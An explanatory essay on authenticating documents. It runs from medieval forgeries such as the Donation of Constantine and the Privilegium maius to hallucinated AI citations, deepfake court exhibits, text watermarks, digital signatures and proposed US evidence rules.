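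This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Source Library ran the detector with very small models. It scored Claude's paragraphs as more machine-like than Leo's only about two-thirds of the time. If 46% of the encyclical had been as machine-like as Claude's paragraphs, the comparison with *Dilexit Nos* would have come out at only about 58%. The English result is some evidence against the 46% figure, but the Italian result is quite close to 58%.

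Source Library used Leo's speeches as another sample of human writing and found that they contain dashes at about the same high rate. It concluded that Leo or his staff like dashes. That is plausible, but Leo became pope in 2025, when his speechwriters could already have been using chatbots. *Spe Salvi* is a safer comparison because it predates chatbots. Source Library accepts that its tests cannot rule out some use of AI in the drafting, and that authorship is hard to establish anyway because the Vatican usually writes such letters collectively.

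## Agreement between witnesses, and records that already contain fakes

A reader who can't date a document from its wording may look for another record that agrees with it. Agreement between two records is strong evidence only if they are *independent*, meaning neither copied the other and they did not both copy a third.

Langlois and Seignobos told historians to count separate observations, not documents, and likelihood ratios show why. Suppose a chronicler would always record a real gift of half an empire, and would record an imaginary one a tenth of the time because of a rumour or a forged document. The chronicler's report multiplies the odds that the gift was real by 10. A second, equally reliable chronicler who worked independently raises this to 100. If the second copied the first, the figure stays at 10, however many others copy them.

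### One decree in many lawbooks

By the late twelfth century, a church lawyer could find the Donation in several respected books. The Pseudo-Isidorian Decretals, which first spread it widely, gave their compiler's name as Isidore, and readers took him to be the famous scholar Isidore of Seville. The collection mixed forgeries with genuine letters and the decisions of real church councils, so a reader who checked a few items might have trusted the rest. Coleman names later collections that included parts of the Donation, including Anselm's and Deusdedit's. All these books count as one witness because they depend on the same text.

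Gratian does not count as a second witness either. Scholars think most chapters headed *Palea* in his *Decretum* began as marginal notes that copyists later moved into the text. Valla knew that the oldest copies of the *Decretum* lacked the Donation. He also argued that the chapter containing it interrupts Gratian's discussion, and that Gratian would have put such a grant beside his account of an agreement made by the emperor Louis the Pious.

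Valla then counted the witnesses to the Donation. An unknown person had added the chapter describing it to Gratian's Decretum. The chapter cited the Acts of Sylvester, whose author is also unknown, for something the Acts do not contain. For a gift of this size, Valla would have expected "gold seals, marble inscriptions, a thousand authors".

### A forged letter on Valla's side

Valla also cited a witness of his own, Pope Melchiades, who held office just before Sylvester. In a letter Valla quoted, Melchiades says that Constantine became a Christian, gave land to the churches, began building St Peter's and handed over his own residence to Peter's successors. Valla concluded that Constantine's real gift was a palace and some estates, made before Sylvester became pope. He thought Melchiades an excellent witness because Melchiades had played the leading part in the events he described.

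The letter is a forgery. Coleman considered it as obvious a fake as the Donation, and so does Levine in *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (online 2019). Melchiades died in 314, before work began on St Peter's, and the letter also mentions the Council of Nicaea, which met in 325. Valla had used anachronisms like these as evidence against the Donation, but he missed them in a letter that supported his case.

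The Donation and the letter, both forgeries, had circulated in the Pseudo-Isidorian Decretals. The letter was also in Gratian's lawbook, and Valla gave it as an example of the many passages there that contradict the Donation. He was checking one forgery against another from a *contaminated record*, a collection used for checking that itself contains fabrications. The letter may not contradict the Donation, since the Latin words Valla took to mean the Lateran palace can also mean Rome, as the seat of empire. Experts made a similar mistake in 1982, when they compared the forged Hitler diaries with handwriting samples by the same forger.

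Valla's case against the Donation doesn't depend on the letter. He may have been right about the palace, but the letter adds no evidence that he was. Bishops met under Melchiades in a house at the Lateran in 313, which suggests that the popes had some use of the site by then.

Valla also cited Eusebius and Rufinus to show that Constantine was a Christian from boyhood. Rufinus was born after Constantine died and was translating Eusebius, so he is not a second witness to the emperor's youth.

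The English bishop Reginald Pecock also rejected the Donation in the mid-fifteenth century, and Levine sees no reason to think he had read Valla. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence against the Donation than Valla's agreement with Cusa, whose book Valla had probably read. Yet Levine notes that much of Pecock's evidence is as suspect as the Donation, and scholars who work separately can still rely on the same bad records.

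### An article that nobody wrote

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, discovered that other scholars were citing an article he had never written, "Education Governance and Datafication". The citations credited it to him and Nelli Piattoeva, a real colleague in the same field. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises how he followed the reference through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treated it as a real source.

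Google Scholar builds its index partly from reference lists. If papers cite a work that Google Scholar cannot find, it may still create an entry for the work, labeled "CITATION". Tay found that the phantom article had 43 citations there. A careful researcher who searched for the title would see an entry with two real scholars' names and a respectable citation count.

Tay also noticed that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Williamson and Piattoeva had published real work on related topics in 2019 and 2020, so a person may have garbled one of those references before any chatbot repeated it. The citing papers may also be misdated.

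In a 2026 paper, Dirk Spennemann examined 137 papers connected with this phantom article and found duplication in nearly 30% of cases. According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, he argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If two papers contain the same false reference, one may therefore have copied it from the other, or a model may have produced the same combination twice. Either way, the second paper is not evidence that the article exists.

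False entries of this kind are becoming more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao and colleagues, looked for references that matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections studied.

This also affects their count of fabrications. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. The Williamson phantom would probably pass that test, so their estimate tends to leave out the fabrications that have spread furthest.

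The people named in a reference are much better witnesses, because they know what they wrote. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. But many false references name nobody who could object. Zhao and colleagues found that the names listed in them were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an existing scholar profile.

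### Moderators, reviewers and editors

When a published paper cites a work, its author, reviewers and editors count as witnesses to that work only if they looked it up. The reference seems to have support from all of them, because the author included it and the others accepted the paper.

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators evidently stopped some of the worst papers, probably because of other faults. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations still got through.

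Most fabricated references also survive journal review. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and report that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower if some of the unmatched references were to genuine works, which the journals were right to keep.

A journal's reputation is only a rough guide. Among biomedical journals, fabrication rates were markedly lower in the most influential tenth and markedly higher in the least influential tenth. Among the rest, the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear pattern.

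Review at computing conferences has the same weakness. Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 papers with fabricated references in the main programme and companion volume of EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One paper at a smaller British and Irish conference had 7.

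Fabrications also take time to appear in the record. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, an article on the *Lancet* audit. Even if authors stopped submitting fabricated references today, journals that do not check for them could keep publishing them for months.

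### Requests for records that never existed

San Diego State University Library's help page *What is an AI hallucination?* says that staff often see invented sources when students try to find them. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* in late 2025 that AI had produced an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library received by email. Some were about historical documents that, if real, would exist in only one copy.

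An archivist's search is better evidence than a second chatbot's answer because the archivist consults the collection, but it may not persuade someone who trusts the chatbot. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which keeps extensive records of past wars, warned in late 2025 that chatbots can invent archival references. It added that when a document cannot be found, the organisation is not necessarily withholding it. The citation may be incomplete, another archive may hold the document, or AI may have invented the reference.

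That warning addresses a difficulty with arguments from silence. If a reader takes every failed search as a sign of concealment, no search can show that the document never existed. A useful reply is to ask where the chatbot's user has seen the document, or who else has quoted from it.

### When several models give the same title

Another possible check is to ask several models for references and keep the ones they agree on. Naser tested this in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which compared ten models. The table groups titles by how many models gave them and shows how often the titles in each group matched a real work in a scholarly database.

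| Models that gave the title | Titles that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

A citation is much more likely to be real when two models produce it than when only one does. Naser attributes this to real papers appearing in the training text of many models, while each model invents different fake ones. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that real titles recur much more often than invented ones when someone repeats a request.

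But the table exaggerates the benefit of agreement. Many of the citations that failed Naser's matching test were probably real works with garbled details. Two models are unlikely to garble a title in the same way, so these citations tend to fall in the first row. The 16.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that models invented the other 83.5%.

If the table also includes answers from the task in which models chose papers from a list, some of the agreement came from models reading the same list, just as two chroniclers can agree because they copied the same book.

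Even without a shared list, models share a great deal of training text. Naser measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of titles they had in common by the number of different titles they gave between them. If each lists ten papers and seven are the same, the overlap is 7 ÷ 13, or about 0.54. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI, had that overlap. Meta's two Llama 4 models had an overlap of 0.31, and most pairs fell between 0.15 and 0.25.

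Agreement between two models from one developer should therefore count for less than agreement between models from different developers, but the table does not separate the two cases. A second model that shares the first one's mistakes adds little, as does searching a second database that lacks the same works as the first.

Different language models can produce the same fabrications as well as the same facts. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, two nonexistent people whose names language models keep producing when someone asks for experts. They appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. 404 Media had also reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, made by three different companies, were all likely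 to use the same made-up name.

Two models will invent the same full title less often than the same name, because a title is much longer. Naser argues that such a match is unlikely because an invented work has no basis in the training text. But the phantom article attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva now has dozens of citations that a model could learn from, and Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will train on papers containing today's fabrications. The effect seems small so far, since the models tested by Topaz and colleagues rarely repeated a fabrication that was already in print. As such references spread, agreement between models will become weaker evidence that a work exists.

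Searching helps because it lets a model consult records outside its training. Tay, in guidance for a university library in Singapore, reports that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references, though they inherit small errors from the index they search. They could presumably inherit a false entry too, and if two tools found the same one, the two results would still count as one witness.

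Keeping only the references that models agree on also discards every genuine work that only one model mentioned, and these works are likely to be less famous. A researcher who wants an obscure but relevant article would do better to look up each title.

### Questioning one model repeatedly

In the story of Susanna, part of the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a married woman of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately and asks what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak. They had agreed on the accusation but not on the kind of tree.

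*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) applies a similar method to a single model. The researchers had models generate computer science references, then asked them directly whether each reference existed. They also asked indirectly, giving the model only the title and asking who wrote the paper. They repeated this indirect question several times, separately, and compared the answers. Models often recalled the right authors for a real paper but gave inconsistent authors for an invented one, so the comparison can expose a fabrication without a search of outside records.

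A model can more easily give a wrong answer when asked directly whether a source exists. In *Mata*, ChatGPT told the lawyer that *Varghese* was a real case. He asked in a conversation where the case had already appeared, and a model's answers depend on the preceding text. Starting a new conversation removes that influence. A model also can't answer a question about a source's authors with a simple yes.

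Naser tried a simpler version, giving each model the same request for references three times. Titles that came up only once matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that came up at least twice. As with agreement between models, the 28.6% probably includes many real works with garbled details.

Asking one model about a reference several times measures how firmly the model recalls it, not whether the reference is true, because the answers don't come from independent witnesses. A model may name different authors each time for a genuine paper it barely remembers, so the paper is wrongly flagged as fake. It may also describe a false reference consistently if it learned the reference from many papers.

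Asking a model to explain itself is even less useful. Spennemann asked ChatGPT 5-mini how it generates citations and concluded that, without verification, it reconstructs plausible references. That conclusion agrees with the experiments described earlier, but the model's answers are weak support for it because the model could have been repeating what people have written about chatbots.

For a reader with an internet connection, searching for the title is usually quicker than any of this. Repeated questioning is more useful to a developer, who can automate it and withhold references the model cannot describe consistently.

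### Defences and corrections after exposure

In 1547, more than a century after Valla wrote his treatise, Agostino Steuco published a book defending the Donation. Steuco ran the Vatican Library and could show that Valla had used a faulty copy. He also appealed to a Greek text of the decree, but this is a translation of the Latin forgery, so it cannot confirm the Latin. John Calvin answered Steuco in the *Institutes*, and Levine cites an English book of 1621 as evidence that the debate was still going on.

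The decree also stayed in Gratian's lawbook. Coleman took the text for his edition from a scholarly printing that began in 1879. Keeping a known forgery in print does little harm when the editors explain what it is, and historians need the text to study it. Readers get no such explanation from Google Scholar's "CITATION" label, because it can appear on both genuine and phantom works.

Authors do not always fix false references after someone points them out, so a corrected list needs checking too. Retraction Watch reported on a published paper in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The author suggested that the list might have been a placeholder, and sent a new draft with 21 sources and PDFs of what she called the originals. Retraction Watch could verify the existence of only four of the 21.

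Correcting a paper does not correct others that copied a false reference from it, and their authors may never hear about the correction. To remove the false evidence for the phantom article attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, editors at many journals would have to correct dozens of reference lists, and Google Scholar would then have to update its entry. When Naddaf and Quill wrote about the problem in April 2026, publishers were still deciding what to do about false references in published papers.

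## Forged documents: physical evidence, digital files and chain of custody

Nobody has ever produced an original of the Donation of Constantine, so Valla could examine only copies of its text. With a supposed original charter or diary, critics can test more, including the material, the handwriting and the account of who has owned it. A digital file has no ink or parchment, and a copy of it is identical to the original, so critics depend much more on records of where the file came from.

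### A gold seal on a false charter

In 1675 Daniel Papebroch, a Jesuit in Antwerp who edited saints' lives, cast doubt on nearly all the surviving charters of the early Frankish kings. Many belonged to Benedictine abbeys, which used them to prove they owned their land. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk in Paris, answered with *De re diplomatica* (1681), the founding work of *diplomatics*, the study of how offices produced documents.

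Mabillon's method relies on the habits of the clerks who wrote a king's charters. They shared a style of handwriting, opening and closing formulas, and set ways of dating, witnessing and sealing. Mabillon started from charters he had no reason to doubt, described the habits of each period, and printed engraved samples of the script for comparison. Part of his book covers the palaces of the Frankish kings, which helps a reader check the place named in a charter's dating clause.

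In *De re diplomatica*, Mabillon told readers to judge all of a charter's features together, since a genuine charter may have one odd feature and a forger may get one right. Papebroch wrote to him that the book had convinced him. Papebroch had correctly identified some forgeries, but he had seen few originals and had also condemned genuine charters.

An Austrian forgery shows why one feature is not enough to judge a charter. In 1156 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa made Austria a duchy and gave its duke modest privileges. In the winter of 1358–59, clerks working for Duke Rudolf IV forged a much grander version, now known as the *Privilegium maius*, and gave it the same date. The table applies Mabillon's checks to the forgery.

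| Feature | What an examiner finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A skilful imitation of twelfth-century writing | Doubtful |
| Seal | Barbarossa's own gold seal, probably taken from the real charter | Passes |
| Dating clause | 17 September 1156 at Regensburg, as in the real charter | Passes |
| Witnesses | Names copied from the real charter | Passes |
| Titles and grants | The rank of archduke, which the emperor's clerks did not use in 1156 | Fails |
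| Comparison with copies of the real charter | The same grant without the extra privileges | Fails |

The seal is genuine and would have impressed most people. The original of the real charter has disappeared, perhaps because the forgers destroyed it after removing the seal. But copies survived elsewhere, and in 1852 the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach used them to show which version was false.

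Rudolf's clerks were less careful with another charter in the set, which quoted letters from Julius Caesar and Nero. The emperor Charles IV sent the letters to the poet Petrarch, who replied in 1361 that Caesar did not call himself "we" in his letters. Petrarch also mocked the date, which gave a Friday in the first year of Caesar's reign but no month or consuls. Even so, Frederick III, an emperor from Rudolf's family, confirmed the privileges in 1453, which made them valid law even though the charter that supposedly granted them was a forgery.

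### The wrong samples of Hitler's handwriting

In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Hitler's diaries. It had paid more than nine million marks for about sixty volumes. Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged all of them.

Local people had supposedly saved the diaries from the wreck of a plane that crashed near Dresden in April 1945 while carrying papers from Hitler's bunker. The crash was real, and *Stern*'s reporter, Gerd Heidemann, had found the victims' graves. But nobody could document where the diaries had been for the next 35 years. Kujau said that an East German general was smuggling them out and that questions would put him in danger.

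*Stern* obtained three handwriting reports before publishing. The experts compared pages from Kujau with other documents attributed to Hitler and concluded that the same person had written both. This was partly correct, because Kujau had also forged many of the comparison documents, which came from Heidemann's collection. Mabillon had avoided this problem by starting from charters he had good reason to trust.

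The German Federal Archives and government laboratories needed less than two weeks after the announcement to show that the diaries were forged. The paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers had not used until after the war, and the bindings contained modern synthetic fibres. These are anachronisms like those in the Donation, but found by a chemist rather than a reader. The archivists also found that Kujau had copied from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes.

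The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper at first vouched for the diaries, partly because it seemed unlikely that anyone would forge so many volumes when a few would do. A forger can now use a language model to generate sixty volumes of diary entries with little effort. The amount of text is therefore no longer evidence of authenticity, although the forger would still have to write it all out by hand on old paper.

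### Old papyrus with new writing

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian of early Christianity at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus about the size of a bank card. Its Coptic text included the words "Jesus said to them, 'My wife'", and King called the fragment the Gospel of Jesus's Wife.

The papyrus passed the kind of tests that had exposed the Hitler diaries. Radiocarbon dating, which measures how long ago a plant or animal died, eventually placed it in about the eighth century, and the ink resembled ancient inks made from soot. But radiocarbon dates the papyrus plant, not the writing, and anyone can buy blank scraps of old papyrus and make ink from soot. A modern date would have proved it was forged, but a competent forger's papyrus would pass about as often as a genuine one, so passing has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

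The text was more revealing. New Testament scholar Francis Watson showed that nearly all of it consisted of phrases from the Gospel of Thomas, an early Christian text in Coptic. Andrew Bernhard then traced the phrases to an online version of Thomas that had accidentally left out one letter. The papyrus left out the same letter in the same phrase.

A second fragment from the same owner, in the same handwriting, contained part of the Gospel of John. In 2014, Christian Askeland noticed that its line endings matched those of an edition printed in 1924, as if someone had copied every second line. As with the *Protocols*, finding the forger's source was enough to show that the text was forged.

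The owner had asked King not to name him. In 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar identified him in *The Atlantic* as Walter Fritz, a Florida businessman who had studied Egyptology in Berlin. According to the papers that came with the fragment, an earlier owner had bought it in Potsdam, East Germany, in 1963, but Sabar found that this man had fled East Germany in 1961. After reading the article, King said the fragment was probably a forgery. Fritz denied forging it.

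The provenance papers could have been false even if the papyrus was ancient, because dealers sometimes invent a respectable history for a looted object. But the papers were the main evidence that the fragment had existed before the internet. Once they were discredited, no other evidence outweighed the copied mistake.

Errors in the writing can reveal a forgery even when the material is old. Fedeli's *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery* describes a Quran fragment at Stanford University, written on reused old parchment to imitate Kufic, a script of the first Islamic centuries. The forger got letter shapes wrong and split words between lines in ways that early scribes did not. The seller had offered the fragment on eBay, and an expert worked out where the old leaf had come from.

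### When only a copy survives

Physical tests need an original. As Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) recall in *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, CBS withdrew a 2004 story about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard because it could not authenticate the documents behind it. The network had only copies, so nobody could test the ink or paper, and critics had to rely on the typing. One critic used Microsoft Word's default settings to retype a memo dated 1973 and got a nearly exact match. The man who supplied the copies later admitted lying about where he got them and said he had burned the papers he was given.

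A digital file leaves critics in much the same position. It may also contain *metadata*, information stored by a device or program about the file, such as the time, the camera model or the software. Metadata can expose a careless forgery, for example when a letter supposedly typed in 2015 was made with a program released in 2024. It is weak evidence that a file is genuine, because free software can change it. New or missing metadata can also cast suspicion on a genuine file, since scanning a letter from 1980 creates a file with today's date, and many messaging services strip metadata from every picture.

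Image forensics looks for signs of forgery in the picture itself. The light-sensitive points on a camera's sensor differ slightly, so each sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern in its photographs. If a forger pastes in a face from another photograph, that area won't match the pattern. Inconsistent shadows and traces of compression can also reveal the edit. A fully AI-generated picture has no pasted area to detect, and heavy compression or a screenshot can erase the sensor's pattern.

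Other programs learn from examples to separate real media from generated media, but often do badly on new material. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested free detectors on fakes that people had circulated in 2024. The detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector whose AUC starts near 1 and falls by half is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts.

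Untrained people can't reliably tell authentic evidence from AI-generated evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. They did no better than chance on images and audio, and worse than chance on video and text. Legal training made no difference, and people were most confident about the type of evidence they judged worst. With only 28 items, a few misleading ones could push the results below chance, but the study still gives no reason to trust judges to identify AI-generated evidence unaided.

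None of these figures covers invoices, letters or certificates, which are harder to check in one respect. If a fraudster has a chatbot write a certificate and saves it as a PDF, the file is an ordinary PDF with no photograph to examine. A detector of AI-written prose could not separate false certificates from true ones either, because an honest gallery might use the same chatbot to write a true one.

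### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds to a model's output. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had started watermarking Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that Google appeared to have been doing something similar with Gemini.

In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts how many words come from the favoured half. Ordinary text should score about 50%, so the detector measures how far the count is above that:

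z = (favoured words − n/2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of words. If 60% of the words in a watermarked text come from the favoured half, z is about 6.3 for a text of 1,000 words, and an unmarked text would almost never score that high by chance. For a certificate of 40 words, z is about 1.3, and more than one in ten unmarked texts would score at least that high.

Unlike metadata, this watermark survives printing and retyping because it is in the choice of words. Rewriting the text can remove it, and a forger can use a model that has no watermark. A watermark, like a prose detector's score, does not show whether a document is false. Masnick objects in the Techdirt article that watermarking places the heaviest burden on people who use the tools properly.

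### Signatures that nobody can move to another document

Rudolf's clerks could transfer Barbarossa's seal because nothing tied it to the words of the charter. A *digital signature*, by contrast, depends on the document's contents. A program reduces the document to a *hash*, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The signer then combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key.

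One widely used method, RSA, works as follows with unrealistically small numbers. The public key is 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and the document's hash is 2. The signer raises 2 to the power of 27 and divides by 55. The remainder, 18, is the signature. To check it, a reader cubes 18 and divides the result, 5,832, by 55. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash. If a forger changes the document and its hash becomes 3, the old signature still gives 2, so the check fails.

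The forger would need the private key to make a new signature, and anyone can work out that key by factoring 55 into 5 × 11. Real keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the key may have been in the wrong hands and the statements in the file may be false. The software that checks the signature can also fail. In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum altered signed PDFs, in one case to show a trillion-dollar refund from Amazon, and 21 of the 22 desktop PDF viewers they tested could be made to report a valid signature on a changed file. The mathematics was sound, but the viewers did not properly check whether the signature covered everything on the screen.

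*Signed provenance* extends the idea to a file's history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program records what it did, such as taking a photograph or changing the colours, and signs that record together with a hash of the picture. Readers can later check the signature and see the recorded steps.

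This signed record is closer to a chain of custody than ordinary metadata is, but its reliability depends on the first device that signs. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer used the multiple-exposure function on one of its cameras to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Even a camera without that flaw can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

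More often, the signed history is missing. Many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture, screenshots don't carry it over, and older files never had one. A missing signature is therefore evidence of forgery only if the supposed source signs everything it issues.

### Asking the office that issued it

The best way to check a certificate, degree or invoice is usually to ask whoever supposedly issued it. The English royal chancery began copying outgoing charters onto parchment rolls in 1199, and a doubtful charter from a well-recorded year can still be compared with that year's roll. A modern registry can check a document against its records in minutes. The person asking should find the issuer's contact details independently, because a forger can print a false telephone number on the document.

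This check also depends on who can add to the records. In the 1980s and 1990s John Drewe, a British con man, sold modern paintings by John Myatt as the work of famous artists. He put forged documents into the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum, so buyers who checked a painting's history would find records supporting it. Drewe went to prison in 1999, and archivists had to work out which of their records were false.

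Art dealers rely heavily on such papers. Center for Art Law's *New Tools for Old Problems* lists provenance, scientific testing and connoisseurship, the trained judgement of an artist's style, as the basis of authentication. The *Financial Times* has reported that language models are now making the papers easier to forge. Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* summarises the newspaper's interview with Olivia Eccleston, an insurance broker at Marsh, who said that fraudsters use chatbots to produce sales invoices, valuations, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity. ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* quotes Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns, who told the newspaper that "you don't have to invent a professorial expert anymore".

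In one insurance claim, an adjuster received dozens of certificates for what Fakti calls a collection of decorative paintings. Accounts of the *Financial Times* story differ on what showed that the certificates were fake. Wilkins credits clues in the metadata, while MEXC mentions identical descriptions of different paintings, and both may be true. The repeated descriptions would be better evidence because they would survive printing and rescanning.

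Wilkins adds that the adjuster concluded the whole collection was fake. False papers are a good reason to doubt a painting, but an owner who has lost the real papers might forge new ones for a genuine work, so the paintings need their own examination.

Some of the owners did not mean to deceive anyone. They asked a chatbot to search old records for their painting, and it invented a history, which they sent to the insurer. This history is a fabricated citation and can be checked the same way, by confirming that the records it names exist. If it names a sale in 1921, the auction house's catalogue should list the painting.

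Grace Best-Devereux, a claims adjuster at Sedgwick, told the *Financial Times* that she may soon be unable to tell from the text alone that something is wrong. If adjusters can no longer rely on bad wording to prompt an investigation, insurers will have to contact the issuers of ordinary-looking papers too, at least for expensive works.

### A witness who did not look like herself

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a landlord–tenant case in California, Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial and submitted videos, photographs and messages as evidence. Two of the videos supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas.

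Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman in these videos had little facial expression and that the picture seemed to loop. The Mendoneses had also submitted a third video of Haas, which looked real. When the judge compared all three, she found that the accent, pauses and gestures were different, the mouth did not match the words, and the people shown "are not the same person", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

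Judge Kolakowski used Mabillon's method of comparing a doubtful item with one that seems sound. Her sample came from the same people as the suspect videos, as it had with the Hitler diaries. The shared source mattered much less this time because she found a mismatch, which meant that at least one of the videos could not show Haas. The handwriting experts who examined the diaries had found a match, which can also occur when one person forges both documents.

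In another exhibit, someone had pasted a man in colour onto a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera. The plaintiffs said one set of messages came from Instagram and another from a Zoom chat, but both had the same menu bar. The metadata contained odd additions, including a claim of copyright, and the judge suspected somebody had edited it.

The judge's best-known argument is weaker. Maridol Mendones said that Haas had supplied the video and that AI had been used to make it. According to the metadata, the video came from an iPhone 6 Plus, and the judge replied that Apple's own AI features require a much newer phone. The lawyer Michael Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in a supposed text message.

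The emoji is a true anachronism because that phone could not have produced the screen in the exhibit. The argument in *Mendones* rules out only Apple's AI features on the phone named in the metadata, which the judge already distrusted. Haas or anyone else could have made the video with another company's program.

Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently in September 2025. She thought excluding the two videos would not be enough, since other fakes might get through. She chose not to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) reports that she later upheld the dismissal.

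She remained suspicious of several other exhibits but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. These two videos were poor enough for a careful judge to catch, but detecting better ones might have required an expert, and nobody in the case was going to pay for one.

### How American courts authenticate an exhibit

Federal courts in the United States set a low standard for admitting an exhibit as genuine. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough. The jury then decides whether to believe that evidence. Under Rule 902, courts accept some documents without any witness, including newspapers and public records with a seal and signature. They also let a qualified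 person certify that a copy of a computer file is exact, usually by comparing hashes, but this shows only that the copy matches the file it was made from.

State courts often follow similar rules. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand. The police never found the device that made the video, so there was no chain of custody from the camera to the court. The defendant argued that AI could have produced the video. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction in October 2026 because he had offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

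The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a rule for such disputes. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls an exhibit an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not genuine. At that stage, a witness who only recognises the people in the exhibit would not usually be enough, because a good fake would fool the witness too. The defendant in *Amyda* would probably have lost under this rule as well, because he had no evidence of a fake to present at the first step.

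At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department pointed out that if nobody can detect a good fake, the evidence required by the draft's first step can't be produced. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, answered that there could be other signs, such as the device a file came from or its place among genuine files. The challenge would therefore often have to rely on provenance. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, worried instead that the first step might be too easy to pass, because a defendant might only have to swear that he was not the person in the video.

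Members also disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Some pointed out that judges have always dealt with forgeries and that submitting one is a crime. Furman replied that AI fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that a jury cannot easily forget a recording. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who responded (1.6%) had faced a deepfake dispute, though that figure leaves out fakes that nobody challenged.

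One answer to the survey shows how the count can miss a fake. It described a man who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after fabricating a recording that led to another person's indictment. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traced the case to a federal court in Texas, where the man had been a confidential informant. The government dropped the charges against the other person, and the fabrication came out only at the informant's sentencing. No judge ruled on whether the recording was genuine, and nobody has established that AI produced it.

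The committee postponed its decision until a meeting with technical experts in the autumn. It also held back draft Rule 707, which covers the reliability of evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial recognition result. Only three of the 59 public comments on that rule supported it without reservation.

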